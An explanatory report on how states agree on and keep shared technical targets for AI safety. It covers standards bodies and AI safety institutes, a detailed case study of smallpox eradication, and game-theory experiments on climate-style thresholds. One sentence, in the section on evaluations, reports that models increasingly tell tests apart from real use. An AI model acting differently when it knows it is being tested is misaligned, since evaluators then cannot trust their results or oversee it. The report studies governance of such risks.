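# How states agree on a shared technical target for AI safety, and why it is hard to hold one

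## What a shared technical target is and what states must do to hold one

A shared technical target is a measurable end state or limit that several states adopt together. Zero cases of smallpox was one, and governments held to it until they reached it. States have also agreed on limits for weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, and on the minimum capital a bank must hold. Anyone with the right data can tell whether states have met these targets, which is not true of most international promises, such as a promise to develop a technology responsibly.

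British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced artificial intelligence, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Principles and standards are not yet a technical target, and negotiators who treat these terms as interchangeable may sign the same text but mean different things by it.

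### Target, measure, standard and threshold

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares AI policymaking today to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. Suppose five neighbouring countries want to regulate road safety better than that, and agree that nobody should die on their roads.

The five countries' target is zero road deaths a year. To know how far they are from it, they need a measure, which is an agreed procedure for finding that distance. Here the measure is a way of counting deaths, so the five have to settle whether a passenger who dies in hospital three weeks after a crash is a road death, and who reports it. The crash test is a technical standard, a written specification for building, testing or managing something. It fixes the speed of the car, the barrier and the dummies,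 so that a carmaker in any of the five countries can run the same test. A speed limit is a threshold, a value that, when crossed, triggers a duty or a danger.

It matters whether crossing a threshold triggers a legal consequence or a physical one. A parliament chooses the speed above which a driver in a town owes a fine, but it does not choose the speed above which a pedestrian will probably not survive being hit. A sensible limit is below that deadly speed, but raising the limit does not make a collision at any given speed more survivable.

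Any one of the four can be sound while another fails. Every car in the five countries may pass the crash test while drunk drivers continue to kill people. A government may lower its reported number of road deaths by no longer counting people who die in hospital, even though just as many people die as before.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a technical standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. HL7 UK, a British body for health-data standards, reproduces this definition. The Croatian standards body, HZN, adds that standards should build on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. AI has few such results so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions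 from over 100 experts, describes the methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as still "nascent".

Standards are also voluntary. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade uses "standard" for specifications that nobody has to follow and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. People often miss this distinction, according to ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). A legislature can easily make a standard mandatory for companies by referring to it in a law.

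Two kinds of threshold are common in AI. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Crossing either one triggers duties, but whether danger begins at the same point is a separate, empirical question. Common usage blurs this distinction. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define a risk threshold as a limit that both separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers specific actions.

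### Acting in parallel and acting together

States can share a target without doing anything jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for cases where parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. It uses "collaboration" when the parties pursue a goal jointly, and "cooperation" to cover both. Scholars have not settled on these meanings, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, so a negotiator should find out how a counterpart uses the terms.

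Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. The signatories undertook no joint work to act on it. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a testing exercise together.

A target alone requires only coordination, since each of the five countries can police its own roads. Measuring and checking usually require states to work together more closely. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, member states may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with agreed sensors, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight, which brings people from both sides to the same airfield. In AI, such close work carries risks because a rival may learn how to build more capable systems or pick up sensitive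 information. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas where those risks are lower, and they suggest that research on verification methods (ways of finding out whether another party keeps an agreement) and on shared protocols may be suitable.

Game theorists use the term "coordination problem" for a situation in which each party wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs. This differs from coordination in the sense above, which describes how states act rather than what they want.

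### Frontier AI, and who builds and tests it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Other definitions are based on danger. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, defines frontier systems as highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The choice of definition affects which models an agreement covers. A model that counts as frontier only because it is among the most capable leaves the category once better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Defining the category by danger keeps that model in, but the number of models in the category grows every year.

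Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all of these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and DeepSeek is Chinese. A state that signs an agreement on frontier AI is therefore largely promising what companies will do. Some companies keep their models on their own servers. Others publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

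An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In an uplift study, researchers give two groups of people the same task, one with the model and the other with only a tool such as the internet. They treat the difference in results as the model's contribution. Red-teamers attack the model to find inputs that make it misbehave. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard or policy, so a company may pass an audit while its model does badly in an evaluation. A good evaluation result is not conclusive either. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark scores do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

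A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capability thresholds it tracks and what it does when a model crosses one. Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the company agrees to add certain safeguards if a model can do a certain thing. Companies word their thresholds differently. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

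Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023 and is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It gets access to many of them before release, but this depends on the companies and on the US government, which blocked that access for a time in 2026. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The agency removed the word "safety" from the centre's name in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

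Ten such bodies form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which includes advice on running and scoring tests so that results from different evaluators are comparable. The guidance deals with the measure, but it is not binding, and the network has no target to go with it.

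### The bodies that write standards

Standards bodies are older than any of these institutes and much broader in scope. The two best known in this field are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations, but their members are national delegations, and each IEC member country has one vote. Most people know the standards better than the organisations that set them. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a forum post that introduced a 2019 report on AI standards, gives camera settings and WiFi specifications as examples.

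ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. An American chairs it, and people from countries including Canada, Japan, Ireland and China led its working groups in late 2024, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The papers of the parent committee's May 2026 meeting list the United States, China and Russia as participating members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Rivals that share no testing network therefore still work on AI standards through the same organization.

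Other bodies differ mainly in who takes part:

- The International Telecommunication Union is an agency of the United Nations, and its work is more political for that reason. Some large American companies have left it over what critics call lax procedures.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers is an independent association whose participants are disproportionately from the United States.
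- CEN and CENELEC are regional bodies. They write the European standards that are to underpin the EU's AI Act.
- Industry consortia consist of companies that write specifications for their own use.

International standards are voluntary, but they can still influence national ones. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, a voluntary World Trade Organization code says that national standards bodies should base their work on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

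It is doubtful that ISO and the IEC can do much for a target on frontier AI, at least at their usual pace. The committee responds to proposals from its members and does not set its own agenda. It typically revises a standard every five years, though it may start sooner, while AI companies release new models within months of one another. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* also found in 2024 that the committees had concentrated on terminology and had only recently turned to management processes. Standards for measurement and testing, which a target would depend on most, needed more work.

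### Seven tasks

Agreeing on a shared technical target and keeping it involves seven tasks. Their order is this report's own, based on the cases in the following sections; no treaty or standards body prescribes it. Negotiators will rarely complete the tasks once in sequence, because what they can measure limits which targets they can choose, and a government that cannot check on its rivals may decide it no longer wants the agreement. Each task has a condition that must hold.

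1. Find out whether interests line up. Each state must expect to be better off keeping to the target than abandoning it, given what it expects the others to do.
2. Choose the target. It must be something people can observe and count, and reaching it must actually reduce the harm that worries them.
3. Make the measure reproducible. Competent teams in different countries who examine the same thing must get the same result, within a margin they have agreed beforehand.
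4. Make compliance checkable. A state must be able to discover a breach early enough to respond to it, by means that the inspected party can accept without giving away its secrets.
5. Bring in the states that matter. The members must between them control so much of the activity that outsiders cannot undo the result.
6. Bind the companies. Every member government must have the legal power, and the will, to make the firms under its jurisdiction do what it has promised on their behalf.
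7. Keep the target and revise it. The members must go on paying for measurement after the danger has faded from the news, and must have a way to change the numbers and tests without negotiating the whole agreement again.

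## A complete example: the eradication of smallpox

Smallpox was a viral disease that covered its victims in a rash and, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, killed at least a fifth of them. Edward Jenner developed a vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed about two million people a year in the late 1950s, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the American think tank CSIS. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to eradicate it, which means permanently ending all cases worldwide. (To eliminate a disease is to reach zero cases in one country or region.) The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, declared smallpox eradicated. No other human disease has been eradicated yet.

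Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the campaign. Fenner and colleagues (1988) write candidly about what went wrong, both in *Lessons and Benefits* and in the other chapters of WHO's official history, but they were among the campaign's leaders and had reason to put a high value on it.

### Getting governments to want it

In 1953 Brock Chisholm, WHO's first director-general, proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox costing about $131,000 a year. Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, Britain and India, replied that smallpox was a regional or even a local problem, and in 1955 the Assembly rejected the plan as unrealistic. That same year it agreed, with almost no dissent, to eradicate malaria, a far more expensive and doubtful target according to the history's chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*.

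The Soviet Union missed this debate because it had withdrawn from WHO in the late 1940s. Soon after its return, Deputy Health Minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed global eradication at the 1958 Assembly. His country had eliminated smallpox by 1936, but the disease kept coming back from Afghanistan and Iran, and Soviet authorities recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. Other countries without smallpox had the same difficulty and had to keep vaccinating people for as long as the disease survived anywhere. According to the Assembly's 1958 resolution, the world was already spending more on controlling smallpox than it would cost to wipe it out where it persisted. Zhdanov's report allowed ten years for eradication, while the Soviet draft resolution allowed only four or five.

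In 1959 the Assembly approved the programme unanimously, which was easy because the vote committed nobody to pay. The director-general had estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would cost about $98 million, while WHO planned to spend about $190,000 on smallpox in 1960. No delegate remarked on the difference. For several years WHO's only full-time smallpox staff were a medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division had 28 professionals at headquarters.

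Some countries made progress anyway, mostly with their own resources. The number of countries and territories where smallpox circulated continuously fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2019), which covers the years 1957 to 1967, describes the early programme as "expansive".

The campaign still lacked the backing of the United States, WHO's largest contributor. CSIS reports that American officials saw it as a Soviet initiative and a competitor to the malaria campaign, which they supported. By 1965 the malaria campaign was in trouble and the Vietnam War was hurting America's image. President Lyndon Johnson's administration also wanted an initiative to mark the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. The US government was already paying for measles vaccination in west Africa, but staff at the CDC, its disease-control agency, thought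 this made little sense because the countries could not afford to continue once the aid stopped. They persuaded the White House to support eradicating smallpox from the region, which might have a lasting result.

The United States had money at stake too, though it had no smallpox. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, reproduce an estimate that the disease cost the country about $150 million in 1968. Vaccination accounted for $93 million of this, and working time lost to vaccination and its side effects for another $42 million. Most of the rest went on checking international traffic. CSIS puts American spending on smallpox control much lower, at $15 million to $20 million a year. By either estimate, the United States soon recovered the $32 million that CSIS says it spent on the global campaign.

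Cold War rivalry delayed the programme at first but later helped it. The Soviet Union could advertise its own success against smallpox, challenge American influence in WHO and reduce imported cases. The United States could display its technology in countries it feared would turn communist, and its aid agency required the programmes it funded to use American-made equipment. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, while the United States gave money and more than 100 technical staff. Because it was a WHO campaign, neither country had to cede the credit to the other.

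D. A. Henderson, an American from the CDC, directed the intensified campaign from Geneva. Soviet leaders objected to him at first, but later told him they had checked him out and trusted him. When they wanted more Soviet staff in the programme, he went to Moscow to help review the candidates.

Even with both superpowers in favour, the decisive vote was close. In 1966 the director-general asked for $2.4 million a year specifically for smallpox. Most industrialised countries opposed large increases in UN agencies' budgets as a matter of policy, and the United States had itself argued against a dedicated WHO budget for smallpox the year before. The Assembly approved the money by the narrowest of margins, according to Miller and colleagues. The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began on 1 January 1967, with the goal of finishing within ten years.

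### Zero cases

Until 1967, governments trying to eradicate smallpox worked in practice towards vaccinating 80% of the population rather than towards zero cases, and they measured their progress in vaccinations. Several countries reported in the early 1960s that they were vaccinating half their people or more every year, yet smallpox remained common there.

In India, smallpox persisted in areas where more than 80% of people had reportedly been vaccinated. A WHO expert committee considered this in 1964 and concluded that the target should be 100%. Assessments in India had already shown that vaccinators had falsified reports and vaccinated the same people repeatedly, and that many vaccinations had not worked. The problem was the measure rather than the level of the target, and a higher target would have further inflated the reported figures without stopping the disease.

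The plan for the intensified programme, which Henderson helped to write, made the number of cases the final test. As long as smallpox kept spreading in a country, the programme there had failed, whatever share of the population it had vaccinated. Vaccinating 80% of the population remained a secondary goal. The chapter *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* explains that this number had no epidemiological basis. It was what planners believed a well-run campaign could achieve.

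Several features of the disease and its vaccine made zero cases a workable target. Villagers and health workers could recognise the rash, and infected people who had no rash did not pass the virus on, so there were no hidden chains of transmission. The virus had no animal host from which it could return to humans. Nobody carried it for years, and survivors were immune practically for life. The vaccine cost one or two US cents a dose. When freeze-dried, it kept for more than a month in tropical heat, and a single dose protected people for at least five to ten years.

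Reaching zero also brings a permanent saving, because governments can stop vaccinating. If they had agreed only to halve the number of smallpox cases, they would have had to vaccinate indefinitely to keep cases at that level. The prospect of stopping gave even countries without smallpox a reason to contribute.

### A vaccine that met the same standard everywhere

A country could vaccinate everyone and still have epidemics if its vaccine was weak. WHO therefore needed a technical standard for the vaccine and a way to test whether laboratories in dozens of countries met it.

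Laboratories measured potency by putting diluted vaccine on the membrane of a chick embryo and counting the pocks, the small white spots the virus produced. WHO required at least 100 million pock-forming units per millilitre. The vaccine still had to meet this requirement after four weeks at 37°C, since most of it was going to hot countries. Producers grew the virus on the skin of living animals and could not keep it sterile, so WHO allowed up to 500 bacteria per millilitre, as long as none caused disease.

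In 1967 WHO surveyed 77 laboratories to find out how their vaccine compared with this standard, asking each for the results of its last three batches. Of the 59 that replied, 31 met the potency requirement in all three batches by their own tests, but only 16 met the heat-stability requirement in all three. Another 15 reported no heat-stability results, probably because they had never done the test, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*.

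Independent tests gave worse results. A Dutch public laboratory in Bilthoven tested 35 batches that producers had offered for the campaign, and 22 failed on potency or heat stability, as did 25 of 39 experimental batches. Some of the failed batches came from industrialised countries. The producers had presumably submitted samples they expected to pass, so the vaccine in ordinary use may well have been worse. Fenner and colleagues conclude that no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in countries with endemic smallpox met the requirements.

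WHO had no laboratories of its own, so it contracted the testing to Bilthoven and to the Connaught laboratories in Toronto, which became its official reference centres in 1969. Before that, a Danish institute had tested donated vaccine when it had time, and producers sometimes waited more than a year for a result. Bilthoven also supplied a reference vaccine and seed virus from which other laboratories could grow their vaccine.

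The standard specified what the vaccine had to achieve but not how to make it. In March 1968 WHO brought together experts from Canada, Czechoslovakia, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and the United States to write a production manual. Within two weeks they had met in Geneva, inspected laboratories in Moscow and Philadelphia, and agreed on a text. They chose the traditional method of growing the virus on animal skin over the newer method of growing it in cell cultures, because producers in poorer countries already knew the traditional method and vaccines made in cell cultures did not yet withstand heat well enough.

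### Finding outbreaks and certifying countries

The vaccine was poor, and so was WHO's knowledge of where smallpox occurred. Governments reported 77,555 cases for 1959. When WHO's staff began to look into reporting, they estimated that governments were reporting no more than 5% of all cases, and later realised the true share was closer to 1%.

The intensified programme therefore set up surveillance, a system for finding and investigating cases. Every hospital and dispensary was to report weekly, even when it had seen no smallpox, and someone was to contact any that failed to report. A team then traced where each patient had caught the disease, isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. There was usually time for this because smallpox spread mainly through close contact, and 10 to 14 days passed between one round of cases and the next.

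In western and central Africa, smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had expected, and teams could stop it by finding and containing outbreaks quickly. Seventeen of 21 countries in the region were free of the disease within two years. Mass vaccination continued, but searching for outbreaks became steadily more important. From September 1973, the Asian countries that still had smallpox deployed tens of thousands of health workers to look for cases. They stopped transmission in Pakistan in 1974 and in India, Nepal and Bangladesh in 1975.

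WHO set numerical standards for finding and containing smallpox outbreaks in 1974. Teams were to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first patient falling ill and begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. No new case was to appear more than 17 days after containment began. Staff later added more indicators than they could analyse, and Fenner and colleagues concluded that following a few indicators closely was more useful than having many.

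Vaccination was easy to check because it left a scar. Soon after a campaign passed through an area, an independent team examined a sample of people there and calculated the share with scars, without relying on the vaccinators' reports.

It was harder to show that a country had no smallpox left. After its last known case, a country had to keep up close surveillance for at least two years, often with special searches, before a WHO-appointed international commission came to verify the result. Reference laboratories tested thousands of skin samples from suspected cases. Staff also checked how completely a country reported chickenpox, which causes a similar rash, because a system that reliably picked up chickenpox would probably have picked up smallpox too. A Global Commission then reviewed the evidence for the whole world, and the Assembly endorsed its conclusions in May 1980. Governments needed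 this much certainty because they were about to stop vaccinating, and a missed outbreak would have spread among people with less and less immunity.

### Countries outside the programme

A single country where smallpox persisted could have reinfected the rest. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result for everyone depends on the state that does least. WHO therefore had to know whether smallpox was still spreading even in non-member countries.

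China was the largest country with which WHO lacked adequate contact. It stopped smallpox transmission in the early 1960s but did not join WHO until 1973, and WHO could not confirm its success until a team visited in 1978. South Africa no longer took part in WHO's work, and colonial powers represented Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia. All three still had endemic smallpox in 1967, and until the 1970s WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with them about the disease. WHO did not have adequate contact with every country until 1979.

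The weakness of some countries caused repeated setbacks. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but returning refugees brought smallpox back after the war of independence. An epidemic spread from South Africa to Botswana. In 1972 WHO confirmed that smallpox had become endemic again in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971. Ethiopia contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but war and refugees had already carried the disease into Somalia, where the campaign had to bring in staff from many countries to end it.

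Most of these governments had good reason to want smallpox gone. Barrett (2007) argues in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that free riding should not have been a problem in theory, since countries stood to gain from doing their part. Some countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, so success depended on whether others would help them.

### Ministries and vaccine makers

WHO could not give orders, so it relied on what Fenner and colleagues call moral suasion. In many countries, it had to persuade people who had not taken part in the vote. About 80% of the delegates to the 1967 Assembly represented health ministries, which were often politically weak, while planning departments decided how governments spent their money. When junior officials failed to act, WHO staff sometimes went directly to the head of state.

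Vaccine makers were also hard to oversee. Some were private firms and others public institutes, and in most producing countries no national laboratory checked their work. WHO could refuse a substandard donation, but for years its secretariat held that vaccine given directly by one government to another was a matter for those two governments. Most foreign vaccine was supplied this way. The Soviet Union gave about 700 million doses directly to other countries between 1961 and 1966, while all donors together gave 47 million through WHO between 1958 and 1966.

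After the 1967 survey, WHO asked every producer that supplied the campaign to send samples for testing, whether or not its vaccine passed through WHO. It could not punish a producer that failed, but it could share the results and offer help. Several governments set up independent controls after seeing how badly self-assessment had worked. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter privately with Soviet officials.

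Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle. The Lister Institute in Britain had the best production technology, and sales of its vaccine partly funded its research. It refused to let the manual's writers visit, fearing they would learn its trade secrets. But it let the head of its vaccine department advise them, and the working paper for the manual drew mainly on the institute's methods.

### Paying for it until the end

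The campaign cost about $298 million. Countries with endemic smallpox paid roughly $200 million, and international sources provided $98 million. Miller and colleagues put the benefits at $1.42 billion a year, about three-quarters of which went to developing countries. They give a benefit-cost ratio of 483 to 1 for the international spending and 159 to 1 for all spending. Barrett puts the global ratio at over 400 to 1.

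Both ratios in Miller and colleagues can be reproduced by assuming that the annual benefit continues for ever and discounting it at 3% a year. Dividing $1.42 billion by 0.03 gives about $47 billion, which is 483 times $98 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the ratio falls to about 145. The benefits are also uncertain, because Fenner and colleagues extrapolated them from estimates for India and the United States. They put India's gain at $722 million a year, but another study put it at $150 million. Even the lower figure was far above the $17 million a year that the campaign cost India, and the estimated worldwide benefit for a single year was more than four times the campaign's whole cost.

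Despite these returns, raising a few million dollars was never easy. WHO's own spending on smallpox, adjusted for inflation, seldom exceeded the original $2.4 million a year. WHO expected voluntary contributions to cover two-thirds of the international funds, but it received no significant donations until more than seven years into the intensified programme. Donated vaccine was also continually in short supply.

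Some of the reasons were administrative. In rich countries the health ministry voted for eradication in Geneva, but a separate development agency controlled the aid money, and the two often communicated badly. WHO had no full-time fundraisers, so smallpox staff had to raise money themselves, without the necessary time or political contacts. The costs also came long before the savings. Health planners in India, for instance, had emergencies to deal with, and the prospect of eventually saving on vaccination gave them little incentive.

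The bifurcated needle, a small two-pronged instrument that came into use during the intensified programme, helped to stretch the vaccine supply. An ampoule that provided 15 to 25 doses with older methods was enough for 60 to 100 with the new needle.

Governments did not have to maintain the campaign after 1980, but some obligations remained. The virus is eradicated but not extinct, because laboratories still hold it. WHO and about 20 countries kept reserves of vaccine in the 1980s, and some governments later built up stockpiles because they feared a terrorist attack. These measures cost little compared with vaccinating whole populations.

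### A model or an exception?

CSIS presents the campaign as an inspiring example of rival powers working together on a common problem, and as a model for other global challenges. There is good evidence for the first claim. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the same measurable target for more than a decade, even though no treaty could compel them to and they were competing for influence in the countries where the campaign took place.

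Those who led the campaign were more cautious about treating it as a model. Fenner and colleagues write that it cannot serve as a template for other diseases, because no other human infection combines the features that made smallpox vulnerable. Miller and colleagues, including Henderson, call it a special case. Barrett writes that the campaign "very nearly failed". The close vote in 1966, the years without substantial donations and the late outbreak in Somalia support his judgement.

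The cautious reading is the better guide for planning another global target. The eradication of smallpox proves that such an effort can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often one will. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only this one has succeeded. If governments were slow to pay for a cheap programme with enormous benefits, they will probably be slower where costs are higher or gains less certain.

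Few diseases are suitable for eradication. According to CSIS, people everywhere must be able to diagnose the disease from easily recognisable symptoms, only humans may carry and transmit it, and there must be a vaccine or another way to stop it. Since the end of smallpox, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication has assessed more than 90 infectious diseases and found seven candidates: polio, Guinea worm disease, lymphatic filariasis, cysticercosis, mumps, measles and rubella.

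Eradication can fail because a disease does not meet a single criterion. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, and by 1928 transmission seemed to have stopped in the Americas. Then cases reappeared, and by 1932 it was clear that the virus also lived in animals, from which it could infect people again. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee success either. The polio campaign began in 1988 and was due to finish in 2000, but it is still going on. Guinea worm disease was down to 13 recorded cases in 2022 but had not been eradicated.

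## Finding out whether states' interests line up

Almost every government stood to gain from the end of smallpox. Negotiators cannot assume this about other targets, because what a state gains by keeping a target usually depends on what other states do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, suggests asking whether a government would want to keep the target if it were certain that every other state would. If it would, negotiators mainly have to build confidence that the others will keep it. If it would not, they need penalties or rewards, because more confidence would not remove the temptation to cheat.

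### Three structures

Imagine two states considering an agreement to hold back from an activity that is profitable but dangerous. The tables below use invented numbers to show how much one state values each outcome, and the other state faces the same choice. In a coordination problem, the numbers might look like this:

| | The other state holds back | The other state goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Your state holds back | 3 | 0 |
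| Your state goes ahead | 2 | 1 |

Your state does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to hold back or to go ahead. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both states prefer the one in which they hold back, but each needs some trust in the other to choose it. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for your state if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back.

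Changing a single number produces a free-rider problem, in which each state gains by leaving the effort to others, whatever they do:

| | The other state holds back | The other state goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Your state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Your state goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

Each state now does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by going ahead.

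A similar table describes a weakest-link problem such as the eradication of smallpox. Suppose each state can make an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Each level of effort costs a state 1, and each level that all states reach is worth 2 to every one of them:

| | Lowest effort among the others: 0 | Lowest effort among the others: 1 | Lowest effort among the others: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your effort: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
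| Your effort: 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Your effort: 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

When all states have the same costs, each does best by matching the least active of the others, so this is a coordination problem among many states. It becomes harder if effort costs one state 3 per level, because that state will do nothing and the others then can't achieve anything. If there are ten states, full effort by all of them would leave nine better off by 2 each and the tenth worse off by 2. The nine could easily compensate the tenth, as richer countries helped poorer ones to eliminate smallpox.

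### The last country with the disease

Because eradication is a weakest-link problem, coordination might seem to be enough. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), shows that it sometimes is not.

His model starts from the basic reproductive rate, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. To stop transmission, a country must immunise at least 1 − 1/R0 of its people. For polio, with an R0 of about 6, that is about 83%. The R0 of measles can be more than twice as high, which raises the share above 91%.

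Suppose every country but one has reached that share. The last country can either control the disease indefinitely, at a yearly cost K in vaccinations and illness, or pay a single sum E to eliminate it and then stop vaccinating. If it discounts future costs at a rate r, elimination is worthwhile when K/r is at least as large as E. (If vaccination is cheap enough compared with the cost of an infection, elimination is the best policy even without the future savings.) For the world as a whole, E is the same but K is larger, because it also includes infections that cross borders. Eradication can therefore be worthwhile for the world but not for the last country.

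Suppose elimination would cost the last of ten countries $100 million. If it saves that country $150 million, the country will act once the others have, and coordination is enough. But if it saves the country only $60 million and each of the other nine $40 million, the world gains a net $320 million while the last country loses $40 million. This is a free-rider problem, and the other countries' success makes it worse, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the last country has less to fear from the disease.

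Barrett concludes that some eradication programmes need international enforcement, which is notoriously weak. The model assumes identical countries and a perfect vaccine, so it cannot show how often a last country would hold out. It also leaves out countries that want to eliminate a disease but lack the means, although such countries mattered greatly in the smallpox campaign.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

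Fear of a catastrophe can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem if states know where the danger begins. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, illustrates this with a game that other researchers devised. Six players have €40 each and can pay into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they lose it all.

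Suppose a treaty requires each of six players to pay €20 towards a target of €120. If one player leaves, the other five do best by cutting their payments to €84 in total. The player who left can then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40. Either option is worth €4 on average, while staying in is worth €20, so the treaty is self-enforcing. In the original experiment, half of the ten groups failed to reach €120, which Barrett attributes mainly to a rule against communicating.

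When nobody knows where the threshold is, however, the theory predicts that each player will again be tempted to leave the effort to others, because doing slightly less makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this prediction in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each also had €20 that they could not spend on chips. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips to reach the danger threshold, every player lost a further sum.

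Before buying chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of their own, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, they played once for real money. Ten groups played each of the four versions of the game. In the simplest, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other three, after the players had bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss (from €10 to €20), the threshold (from 100 to 200 chips) or both.

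Suppose the threshold is known and every player gives 15 chips. Each player pays €6 for the chips, keeps €5, and earns €7.50 from the group's 150 chips. With the €20, that makes €32.50. If one player gives nothing while the others give 15, that player keeps all €11 and earns €6.75 from the others' 135 chips. But the group misses the threshold, so the player loses €15 of the €20 and ends with €22.75. Nobody gains by cheating if the others cooperate. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with €16, and no single player can do better by giving. This is therefore a coordination problem with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

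With an unknown threshold, each additional chip between 100 and 200 makes a catastrophe one percentage point less likely. That is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20 to that player, but €2.00 to the group as a whole. Cheap chips alone cannot reduce the risk, because the group has only 100 of them and catastrophe is still certain at that number. If all ten players give all their chips, each ends with €30. If one player instead withholds the ten expensive chips, that player can expect €38.

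| Version | Mean proposal for the group | Mean pledge per player | Mean chips given by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only loss uncertain | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only threshold uncertain | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had given far less than promised. When players did not know the threshold, only four of 20 groups gave enough to reduce the risk at all. The best of these still faced an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four lost the wheel spin that decided the outcome. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

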